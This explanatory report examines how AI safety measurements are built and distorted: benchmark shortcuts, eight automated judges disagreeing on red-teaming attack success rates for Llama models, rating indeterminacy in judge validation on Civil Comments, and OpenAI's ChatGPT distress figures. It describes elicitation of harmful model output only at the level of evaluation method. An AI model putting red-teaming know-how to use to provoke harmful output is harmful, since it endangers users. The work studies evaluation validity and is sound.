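Barrios and Barrios also released a smaller set of 88 pairs in which the safe and unsafe images match in size. The size rule is right half of the time on this set, which is no better than guessing. The ranking of 14 open models also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two versions. Some of that change may be due to chance, because 88 pairs are too few to separate models with similar scores.

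The other shortcuts came from the benchmarks' design. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe versions of a case use the same image with different requests. Seven of the 14 models separated safe from unsafe cases better without the image than with it. The labels are a weak test of whether a model understands a dangerous scene, though they may be good for testing whether it understands a dangerous request.

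Even a score that isn't inflated by shortcuts may not reflect the answers users receive. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the unsafe scene a higher risk score in 88% of the MSSBench chat pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%, because its cutoff for "unsafe" was often in the wrong place. For 150 of the pairs, the researchers also had it answer the user's request without any instruction to consider safety. By majority vote, three language models judged that it had mentioned a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. When asked about the trains, it gave camera settings and didn't mention the track.

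## Eight automated judges scoring the same answers

Attack success rates, which measure how often people can provoke a chatbot into harmful output, are harder to check than labels in a benchmark of fixed texts. Researchers can relabel fixed texts, but a chatbot writes new answers every time, and usually only an automated judge labels them.

### Borrowed definitions of harm

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches.

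In many of these studies, then, the judge supplies the definition, and the judges vary widely. Fourteen papers searched the answers for refusal phrases, 39 used a classifier and 35 prompted a language model, often in combination. One prompt asks only for a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5. Another lists 14 kinds of harm, the same 14 as in BeaverTails.

The review covers papers from major conferences that describe their work as red teaming, so the proportions may differ in company reports and preprints.

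### Eight judges, 1,040 labelled answers

Wan and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from a public test set and gave them to two older open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used two methods of eliciting harmful output, which produced 2,080 answers, and had eight judges score each one. The paper's first author also labelled all 1,040 answers from the first method, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 successes.

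The simplest judge counts an answer as a success if it contains none of 37 phrases such as "I cannot". Three others are classifiers: Llama Guard 3 (a later version of Meta's guard model), the classifier released with the HarmBench benchmark, and OpenAI's moderation service. The remaining four use GPT-4o, each with a different prompt taken from the reviewed papers. Two of these prompts ask for a score and two ask for a verdict. One prompt of each type includes criteria for harm.

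| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
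| GPT-4o, verdict, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, score, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, verdict, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The last three columns compare each judge with the human labels on both models together. The rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, both for Llama-3. Pooling the two models' answers narrows the range to 3.2–6.5%.

All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, accepted 10 as successes, and disagreed about the other 112. The disputed answers include 39 of the 48 that humans had labeled as successes.

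A judge can match the human annotator's overall rate while disagreeing about which answers to count. GPT-4o, with the prompt that asks for a score without criteria, gives an overall rate of 4.6%, exactly the human figure, because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms happen to cancel out. A third of the answers it counts are ones the annotator did not count.

The choice of judge mattered little when the difference was large. The second method of eliciting harm worked on most requests, and every judge scored it at least 58 percentage points higher than the first. The two models were much closer, and the judges did not all agree on how they compared.

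### How two judges reversed the order of two models

The first method succeeded 22 times on Llama-2 and 26 times on Llama-3 according to the human labels, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of the eight judges also scored the two models within one point of each other. But the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, and OpenAI's moderation service made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2.

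The published rates and error counts are enough to work out where each judge went wrong.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the human labels | 22 | 26 |
| HarmBench classifier: successes found | 17 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier: false alarms | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI moderation: successes found | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation: false alarms | 11 | 34 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. If it had counted these 14, its rate for Llama-3 would have been 4.6% instead of 1.9%, and the gap between the models would have disappeared. On Llama-2, its five misses and six false alarms almost cancelled out.

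OpenAI's service made the opposite error, with 34 false alarms on Llama-3. The phrase-matching judge identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons. Without those 32, the service would have flagged only eight Llama-3 answers, or 1.5%, and Llama-3 would have looked safer than Llama-2 unless many of the 11 false alarms on Llama-2 were also refusals.

The HarmBench result, with a p-value of 0.03, is no longer significant after correction for the number of judges tested, while the result from OpenAI's service remains significant. But a team that used only the HarmBench classifier would have made one comparison, so it would have had no reason to apply the correction and would probably have reported that Llama-3 was safer.

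### Definitions, errors and cutoffs

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. OpenAI's service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxic-language classifier but left it out of the comparison because it flagged three of the 1,040 answers and none of the 48 successes. Most of the harmful answers gave instructions in polite language. These tools may work well under their own definitions of harm, but those definitions don't suit this comparison.

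The flagged refusals are errors, because a refusal to explain how to build a bomb isn't a successful attempt to elicit harm under any sensible definition. The service scored the answer without the request, and the mention of a bomb was apparently enough to trigger the flag.

The HarmBench classifier's misses are harder to explain. It checks whether the answer is an unambiguous instance of what the request asked for, and a believable piece of fake news would seem to pass. The error counts can't show whether the classifier applied a stricter standard to misinformation than the annotator did or made mistakes.

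A third kind of difference comes from the cutoff applied to the judge's ratings. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a rating of 3 or more counted as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 counted, as in some of the reviewed papers. The stricter cutoff also lowered kappa with the human labels from 0.65 to 0.31. The cutoff mattered much less for the prompt with a scale from 0 to 10, where success rates stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because GPT-4o scored most answers at one end of the scale or the other.

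These causes need different fixes. A cutoff is easy to report and recompute. A better judge can reduce errors, but greater accuracy won't settle whether to count misinformation.

### Doing what was asked and causing harm

In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for fake news and the model writes a joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that the story is false. The model has more or less done what the user asked, but hardly anyone would believe the story, so it is hard to see what harm it could do.

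A judge that checks for refusal phrases counts the headline as a success. A classifier's verdict may depend on whether its taxonomy includes misinformation. A person might well consider the headline harmless and not count it as a success. The same problem is more serious when a model answers the question about the sister with a list of hiding places.

The annotator's rule combined the two standards according to the severity of the request. For weapons, hacking or serious violence, an answer counted if it offered steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation or insults, the content had to be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. Another team could just as reasonably require working instructions in every case, and would then report a lower rate.

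Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. It also includes innocent but risky requests, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A judge that checks only for compliance can't score such a case, because the model should answer the question, provided its answer is correct.

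Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a research grant programme, recommends stating precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and counting both harm and excessive refusal as failures. The attack success rate measures only harm, so a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%.

One person assigned all of the human labels, using a rule fixed in advance after a pilot on 520 other answers. Applying the rule still took judgement and knowledge. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, yet may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. A second annotator might therefore have disagreed most about misinformation, the category behind the HarmBench classifier's low rate for Llama-3. The other reversal is more certain, since few people would count the 32 refusals as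 successes. Because the labels came from one person, the kappas measure how closely each judge matches that person's reading of one rule, so they are a weak basis for choosing a judge when several verdicts are reasonable.

### When two success rates can be compared

Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a claim requires.

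People who publish attack success rates, such as 65% and 40%, usually want to conclude that one system is safer, or one method of attack more effective, in general. To support that conclusion, the rates must do more than show which result was higher on one test. They must estimate the probability that an attempt of a certain kind will succeed.

That probability has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what counts as success, which requests are of interest, and the conditions for the attempts, including how many tries each request gets.

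The two probabilities must also be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published red-teaming study that compared two that weren't. It reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for another. For the first method, its researchers generated 392 answers per request and in effect counted the request as a success if any answer was harmful. For the second, they generated one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The first method might still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

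Finally, the measured rates have to reflect the probabilities they stand for, and either the requests or the judge can prevent that. One much-cited set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Its makers reported that attacks involving political activities, which OpenAI bans, succeeded over 80% of the time on two of the company's models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in the other seven. A high success rate on such requests may only mean that the models answered questions they were allowed to answer.

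If the probabilities are comparable and the measurements valid, the rates can support a conclusion about safety. This argument seems sound, but its last step requires more than a ranking needs, because a judge can be wrong about two models' rates and still rank the models correctly.

### Using the same judge for every model

One reply is that if everyone used the same judge, its quirks would affect all models alike, and the comparison would be fair even if the absolute rates were inaccurate. Benchmarks such as HarmBench specify a single judge partly for this reason.

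Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that makes it possible to test the reply. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The expected attack success rate (ASR) with one answer per request is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a judge marks 80% of real successes and 5% of real failures as successes, whichever model wrote the answer. Two models with true success rates of 20% and 10% will then have measured rates of 20% and 12.5%. The measured gap is 7.5 points instead of 10, but the models are still in the right order. The order will be right as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both models and it counts real successes more often than failures.

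A judge can distort the comparison between two models when its error rates depend on the model. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each one's answers, but it measures a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge counts as successes 76% of the first model's actual successes and 16% of its failures, but 90% and 30% for the second. Checking that a judge is equally accurate on both models therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

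Wan and colleagues' results show this happening with real models, since each judge scored answers from both Llama-2 and Llama-3. Measured against the human labels, the HarmBench classifier found 77% of the successes on Llama-2 but only 38% on Llama-3. OpenAI's service wrongly counted 2.2% of the failures on Llama-2 as successes, and 6.9% on Llama-3. If only 5% of answers are real successes, that rise in false alarms is enough to double the measured success rate.

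Chouldechova and colleagues cite another study with model-specific errors, in which two judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful ones. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Even when the same judge scores both models, their ranking depends on which judge is used.

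The reply is still partly right, because a shared judge removes one source of confusion between studies. Six of Wan and colleagues' eight judges would also have led to the correct conclusion that the two models hardly differ. But nobody could have identified those six without labelling some answers from each model.

A judge can apply a definition consistently even when the definition is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a judge that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful. It would make no errors by that definition on any model's answers, but its rankings of the models would have nothing to do with safety.

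### Judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five methods of eliciting harm, then tested the judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Average accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing (the paper gives 57% in one place and 53% in another). Accuracy varied with the model, the method and the topic of the request, and changing a judge's cutoff didn't help much.

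The HarmBench classifier was right about as few as 45% of one model's answers in this study, but about 97% of the 1,040 answers in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from which answers people labelled. To save effort, *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People judged just 1,437 of these, or 22%, harmful. This removes the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. It also means a judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, however well it did on ordinary answers.

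The result therefore applies to difficult answers, and the title is too broad if read as covering all answers. But difficult answers determine the published success rate in studies that give a method many tries. One of the five methods generates up to 10,000 answers per request, and researchers usually declare success as soon as the judge flags one. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, 1,000 safe answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

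In one of the paper's comparisons, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards. That correction is rough, because it misses any harmful answers among those StrongREJECT didn't flag, which nobody labelled. It also doesn't account for the higher chance that at least one answer is harmful when a request has several flagged answers. The paper's recommendation to collect several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, still seems sensible.

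The human labels also follow a different rule from Wan and colleagues'. They rate compliance from 1 to 5, and partial compliance or more counts as harmful, even for code that wouldn't run. The Tesla joke might well have counted as a success under this rule, despite its disclaimer. A stricter rule about consequences would have lowered the corrected rates further.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. When three judges had all misjudged an answer, the fourth tended to misjudge it too. Three of the four judges had accuracies of just 17%, 23% and 30% in such cases.

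The researchers also propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests, out of 100, on which the judges did best. This raises average accuracy to 70% but also changes what the benchmark measures, because a model could be unsafe mainly on the 59 dropped requests. If misinformation is generally as hard to judge as it was for two of Wan and colleagues' judges, a benchmark chosen this way would tend to leave it out.

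### Which answers to label

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, report the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, check the judge against a small labelled sample, and consider repeating comparisons with a second judge. Chouldechova and colleagues add that this check should cover each model and method separately. Researchers who know the error rates can then correct the published figure.

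A random sample is inefficient for this when successes are rare. A random 100 of the 1,040 answers would contain about five successes, too few to estimate how many a judge misses. Labelling the 122 answers that at least one of the eight judges had counted as successes would have found at least 45 of the 48 successes, because Llama Guard 3 alone missed only three. Catching any kind of harm that all eight miss would still require labelling a random sample of the answers that every judge rejected.

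## Civil Comments: letting raters accept more than one answer

Checking an automated judge against human labels works only if the labels record what people think. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable usually has to pick one, and that label looks the same as one from a rater who had no doubt. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this hidden doubt affects which judge a team selects.

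The study compares two ways of collecting ratings. In a forced choice, the rater picks one option, while in a response set, the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Someone unsure about the question on hiding self-harm could therefore mark both "safe" and "unsafe" in a response set.

Their earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), gives two reasons why an item can have more than one correct answer. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to settle on one interpretation, as when nobody knows whether the sister exists. It is vague if it doesn't say where to draw the line, as when a policy leaves "enable" undefined. In a simulation, scoring models against single gold labels underestimated their performance, since a model can be marked wrong for an answer that is also correct.

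### From what raters accept to what they pick

The 2025 model has three stages. First, each rater has a stable set of options that they find reasonable. An error, such as misreading the comment, may then change that set. Finally, if the task allows only one answer, the rater picks one option from the resulting set.

Let $\theta^*$ list the shares of raters with each stable response set. A matrix $E$ describes the errors, and a matrix $F$ describes how raters pick one option from each set. The forced-choice shares $O$ and the response-set shares $\Omega$ are then

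$$O = F E\,\theta^*, \qquad \Omega = \Lambda E\,\theta^*$$

where $\Lambda$ simply counts an option whenever a rater's set contains it.

Suppose 100 raters read a comment and make no errors. Thirty-five think only "toxic" is reasonable, 35 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 accept either label. If they must choose one, 20 of those 30 pick "not toxic" and 10 pick "toxic".

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
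| Forced choice | 45% | 55% |
| Response set | 65% | 65% |

A filter that blocks a comment when at least half of raters call it toxic would allow this one under forced choice and block it under response sets. But 65% of raters also find "not toxic" reasonable, so a filter that allows any comment at least half of raters accept as "not toxic" would allow it. Response sets show how ambiguous a comment is, but the operator still has to decide whether to block it.

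Guerdan and colleagues summarise the hidden doubt with a sensitivity parameter, $\beta$. It is the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. Here 55 people picked "not toxic" and 20 of them also accepted "toxic", so $\beta$ is 20/55, or 0.36. Given $\beta$, the forced-choice shares are enough to recover the share who accept "toxic":

$$\Omega_{\text{toxic}} = O_{\text{toxic}} + \beta\,O_{\text{not toxic}}$$

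Without $\beta$, forced-choice ratings don't determine how many raters accept "toxic". If 45 of 100 raters choose "toxic" and 55 choose "not toxic", the share who accept "toxic" could be as low as 45%, if each rater accepts only the answer they chose, or as high as 100%, if they all accept both. More raters would make the 45% more precise without narrowing this range.

### How a judge can match the picks and miss the views

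Suppose two automated judges rate the same comment many times. Judge A has the same response sets as the 100 people, but picks "toxic" whenever a set contains both answers. Judge B's response sets always contain a single answer, which is "toxic" 45% of the time.

| | Picks "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Judge A | 65% | 65% | 65% |
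| Judge B | 45% | 45% | 55% |

Judge B matches human raters perfectly on forced choice, where judge A is 20 points off, but A matches them perfectly on response sets. If the operator blocks comments that at least half of raters could accept as toxic, A leads to the same decision as the human raters and B leads to the opposite one. A team that validated the judges in the usual way, by forced choice, would still choose B.

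Guerdan and colleagues prove that a forced-choice measure is guaranteed to rank judges in the same order as a response-set measure only under a condition that seldom holds in practice. They recommend comparing the response-set shares directly, using the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{average over items of } \sum_k \left(\Omega^{J}_k - \Omega^{H}_k\right)^2$$

Here $k$ runs over the options, $J$ stands for the judge and $H$ for the human raters. Judge A's error on the comment is 0, and judge B's is 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.05.

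### Nine judges on eleven rating tasks

The main experiments tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama, and the tasks covered properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. Each model answered every item ten times in each format, so the researchers could measure each model's $\beta$ directly. On the fluency of summaries, $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Models that seem to disagree may therefore differ in what they do when unsure, as well as in how they define the property.

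The researchers used each agreement measure to select a judge, then tested that judge on filtering and on estimating prevalence. They scored filtering by how often the judge's decision to allow or suppress an item matched the decision based on human ratings. They scored prevalence estimates by the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate.

Judges selected with forced-choice ratings did up to 31% worse at these jobs than judges selected with response sets. The 31% seems to mean a difference of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because Guerdan and colleagues describe a 28% increase in bias on the fluency task as misestimating the rate of fluent summaries by an additional 0.28. An error of that size would be very large for a published harm rate, but 31% is the worst result, and on some tasks both approaches led to the same choice of judge.

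In an example from the code documentation for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-Mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

### Which judge Civil Comments selects

Civil Comments is a public dataset of news-site comments that people rated for toxicity. An early version of the 2025 paper includes a case study of 200 of these comments. The share of raters who had called each comment toxic ranged from about 10% to 50%, and the sample was spread evenly across that range. The judges had three options, "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic". One prompt asked for the option that fitted best, and the other asked for all options that "could reasonably apply".

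Nobody had collected response sets from the human raters. The researchers therefore assumed values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.4 and calculated which comments would count as toxic under each. They then checked which judge each agreement measure selected:

- The hit rate, the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches people's, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- Cohen's kappa selected Mistral Large.
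- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution of answers is from another, and the result depends on which comes first. With the human answers first, it heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer many people gave. This version selected Mistral Small.
- With the judge's answers first, KL divergence penalises answers that people rarely gave. It selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

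The table shows the share of comments on which each selected judge's decision matched the human decision.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge when $\beta$ was 0.2 or less, and Mistral Small was the best when it was 0.3 or more. The forced-choice measures don't depend on $\beta$, because they use the same human picks at every value. Choosing a judge by hit rate therefore gives the right one in the first three rows and the wrong one in the last two.

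The figures for Mistral Small also show how much the assumption changes the human labels. Its decisions matched the human ones on only 6% of comments when $\beta$ was 0, but on all of them when $\beta$ was 0.4. Its own decisions stayed the same, so the human decision must have switched on the other 94%. Raising $\beta$ can only turn "not toxic" into "toxic", so the share of comments with a human label of "toxic" rose from at most 6% to at least 94%. Mistral Small did so well in the last row because it flagged nearly everything, and a judge that flagged every comment would have scored at least 0.94.

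Guerdan and colleagues conclude that forced choice understates toxicity. This follows from the definitions whenever some raters would accept both answers, because everyone who picks "toxic" accepts that answer, and so do some who pick "not toxic". By the same reasoning, forced choice understates how many people would accept "not toxic". In the example with 100 raters, that share rises from 55% to 65% when raters can give both answers. The case study doesn't show this second effect because it assumes that people who picked a toxic option would have accepted nothing else.

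### Doubt within a person and division between people

Soft labels, the vote shares that some teams use to train classifiers, don't record all the answers each rater would accept, because each vote is still a forced choice. Suppose 50 of 100 raters are certain that one comment is toxic and the other 50 are certain that it isn't. For a second comment, all 100 accept both answers and choose by coin toss. Both comments get a soft label of about 0.5. But the response-set shares, which count every answer a rater accepts, are 50% each for "toxic" and "not toxic" on the first comment and 100% each on the second.

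If every rater marks at least one option, the share who accept both is

$$\Omega_{\text{toxic}} + \Omega_{\text{not toxic}} - 1$$

This is 0 for the first comment and 1 for the second. More context or a clearer rule might settle the second comment, while the first needs a decision about whose view should count. In the HS-Brexit tweets on which Muslim immigrants and other raters completely disagreed, response sets could have shown whether anyone on either side also saw the other answer as reasonable.

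Letting raters accept more than one answer is meant to record their own doubt, but depending on how they understand the instructions, they may report disagreement between people instead. Someone who is sure that a comment is toxic may also mark "not toxic" because other sensible people would defend it. Asking raters which answers they would personally be willing to give might reduce the problem.

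Response sets also don't show which way a rater leans when they accept both answers, whereas forced choice does. Of the 30 raters who accepted both, 20 leaned towards "not toxic". A team that wants to know both what people accept and which way they lean has to ask for a response set and a forced choice.

### Results that rest on an assumed $\beta$

The real human data in these experiments are forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues took the range of $\beta$ for people from values measured in language models, although their own results show that models differ widely in how they handle doubt. The experiments show that the choice of judge can depend on $\beta$, but not what $\beta$ is for people rating comments. In the Civil Comments table, that value determines whether Mistral Small is the best judge or a very bad one.

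The case study also applies a single $\beta$ to all 200 comments. Under that assumption, a comment counts as toxic when the share of raters who picked "toxic" reaches

$$p = \frac{\tau - \beta}{1 - \beta}$$

where $\tau$ is the required share of response sets that include "toxic". With $\tau$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.36, the cutoff is about 21% of the votes. Using response sets then produces the same decisions as lowering the threshold on ordinary votes, which an operator could do without asking anyone a new question.

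Doubt probably varies between comments, which would make real response sets more useful. When $\beta$ is 0.4 and 90% of raters call a comment "not toxic", the formula implies that 46% of all raters would accept "toxic". That is believable for a sarcastic insult but not for a harmless remark that a few careless raters flagged.

The sample also makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary traffic, because it contains no comments that nearly everyone considers harmless or that a clear majority considers toxic. At any $\beta$ below 0.5, a comment with no toxic votes stays below the 50% threshold, and one with a toxic majority stays above it.

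The human raters could also answer "hard to say", an option the judges did not have. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) keeps this option in its prompt for language models that relabel the same comments, whereas the case study counted human answers of "hard to say" as "not toxic". The original answers may therefore show some of the doubt that $\beta$ is supposed to represent, and the share of raters who chose "hard to say" would have been a useful check on the assumed values of $\beta$.

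### Collecting response sets from people

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. If the instructions tell everyone who finds both answers reasonable to choose "maybe", each response set leads to a different option, so the forced choice loses no information. An undefined "hard to say" option doesn't prevent this loss, because one rater in doubt may choose it while another guesses.

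For existing datasets, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample and using it to estimate how people turn response sets into picks. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing the true relationship, but 100 may be too few when many items are near the threshold. Suppose raters pick "not toxic" in 55 of 100 paired ratings and also accept "toxic" in 20 of those 55. The 95% confidence interval for $\beta$ then runs from about 0.24 to 0.49. On Civil Comments, the best judge changed at a $\beta$ somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

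For teams that have only forced-choice ratings, the paper recommends KL divergence with the human answers as the first argument, while the code's documentation recommends a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Civil Comments results are a reason to estimate $\beta$ before relying on either recommendation. If people had no hidden doubt, the judge selected using KL divergence matched only 6% of the human decisions.

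The extra work for raters is uncertain. The documentation for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* suggests that response sets might even save effort on yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to agonise over a single answer, but could take longer when there are many options. Three options allow seven non-empty response sets, and a five-point harm scale allows 31, so a small paired sample isn't enough to estimate how raters choose a single answer from each set. The method doesn't cover continuous scales, such as the 0-to-100 ratings in PluriHarms.

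Careless ratings can also distort how judges are ranked. If hurried raters mark "toxic" whenever they see a swear word, a judge that does the same will look better than it is. According to the documentation, noisy response sets still rank judges reliably because the noise affects only the human ratings. But the proof covers only cases where human errors don't favour one judge over another. The researchers' simulated judges met that condition because they differed from people at random.

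Raters who accept everything are a special case of this. If 20% of raters mark both options on every comment, "toxic" reaches the 50% threshold when only 37.5% of the others accept it. If all raters did this, every comment would get identical results, whereas forced choice would still show which way people leaned. The documentation argues that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty and that designers can adjust $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ to 0.6 would restore the 50% requirement for the other raters in this example, but the team would first need to know what share of raters mark both options every time. Including some comments with an obvious answer would help identify them, because a rater who marks both options on "Have a nice day" is probably not expressing doubt.

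## ChatGPT distress figures and AILuminate grades: how boundaries change published rates

A classifier that wrongly flags one comment in a thousand is accurate enough for most moderation, but the same error rate can badly distort an estimate of something that affects only one or two users in a thousand. OpenAI published such estimates in 2025 for signs of distress among ChatGPT users. AILuminate, an industry benchmark for chatbots, has a similar problem because its top grade requires a violation rate below one in a thousand.

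### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

The distress figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They cover three kinds of conversation, each with a rate per user and a rate per message.

| | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%: possible signs of an emergency | 0.01%: same wording |
| Suicide | 0.15%: explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%: explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent |
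| Emotional reliance | 0.15%: potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03%: same wording |

Out of every million weekly users, 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

The rates per user are higher because most of a distressed person's messages may be about something else. If flagged users send an average of $f$ flagged messages a week, and users in general send an average of $m$ messages, then

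$$\text{message rate} = \text{user rate} \times \frac{f}{m}$$

For emotional reliance, $f/m$ is 0.03/0.15, or one fifth. If the average user sends 50 messages a week, a flagged user sends about 10 that indicate attachment. The same calculation gives about 7 messages for psychosis or mania, but the published 0.01% could have been rounded from any value between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the number of messages could be between 3 and 12.

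The calculation doesn't work for suicide because someone who hints at wishing they were dead, but mentions no plan or intent, adds to the message rate but not the user rate. The share of users who meet the message rate's broader wording must be higher than 0.15%, unless every user who expresses suicidal thoughts also explicitly indicates a plan or intent. Neither rate covers self-harm without suicidal intent, so the question about how the sister might hide her cutting would probably not count in either.

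The rate also depends on the weekly window. Over four weeks, the share would stay at 0.15% if the same people were flagged every week, but approach 0.6% if different people were flagged each week.

OpenAI warns that some users show signs of more than one type of risk. The three user rates add up to 0.37%, but the share of users with at least one type would be that high only if the groups didn't overlap. If they overlapped as much as possible, the share would be 0.15%.

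The company also says that the figures are initial estimates that may change materially as its taxonomies, its methods and users' behaviour change, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable. A rise in the suicide figure to 0.20% in a future report could reflect more distress or a broader definition.

A later post, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports improvements in ChatGPT's responses but no new prevalence rates. The post explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different if the user showed signs of distress earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation. A classifier that reads one message at a time will therefore miss some implicit indicators that it would catch if it also read the user's earlier messages, so the measured rate will depend on how much of the user's history the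 classifier reads.

### What the clinicians agreed about

Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These percentages don't measure how often clinicians would agree that a user was at risk, which is the judgement behind the prevalence figures.

OpenAI doesn't report what share of responses the clinicians rated undesirable, so kappa is unknown. If they rated half undesirable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rated a fifth undesirable, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is between 0.09 and 0.28.

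The same clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI measured improvement in two other ways, both against the August version of GPT-5. The table gives the reduction in undesired responses, with the last column calculated from the published compliance rates.

| | Production traffic | Clinicians, difficult cases | Automated tests, difficult cases |
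|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

The clinicians saw the largest improvement on suicide, where the automated tests showed the smallest. This may be because the baselines differed, as GPT-4o and the August GPT-5 may have had different weaknesses.

The choice of test cases may also have increased the automated gains. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models grade the company's standard safety tests, which it built around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that fails as often as the existing ones, but on different cases, would score better on these tests. OpenAI cautions that the tests' error rates don't represent average traffic.

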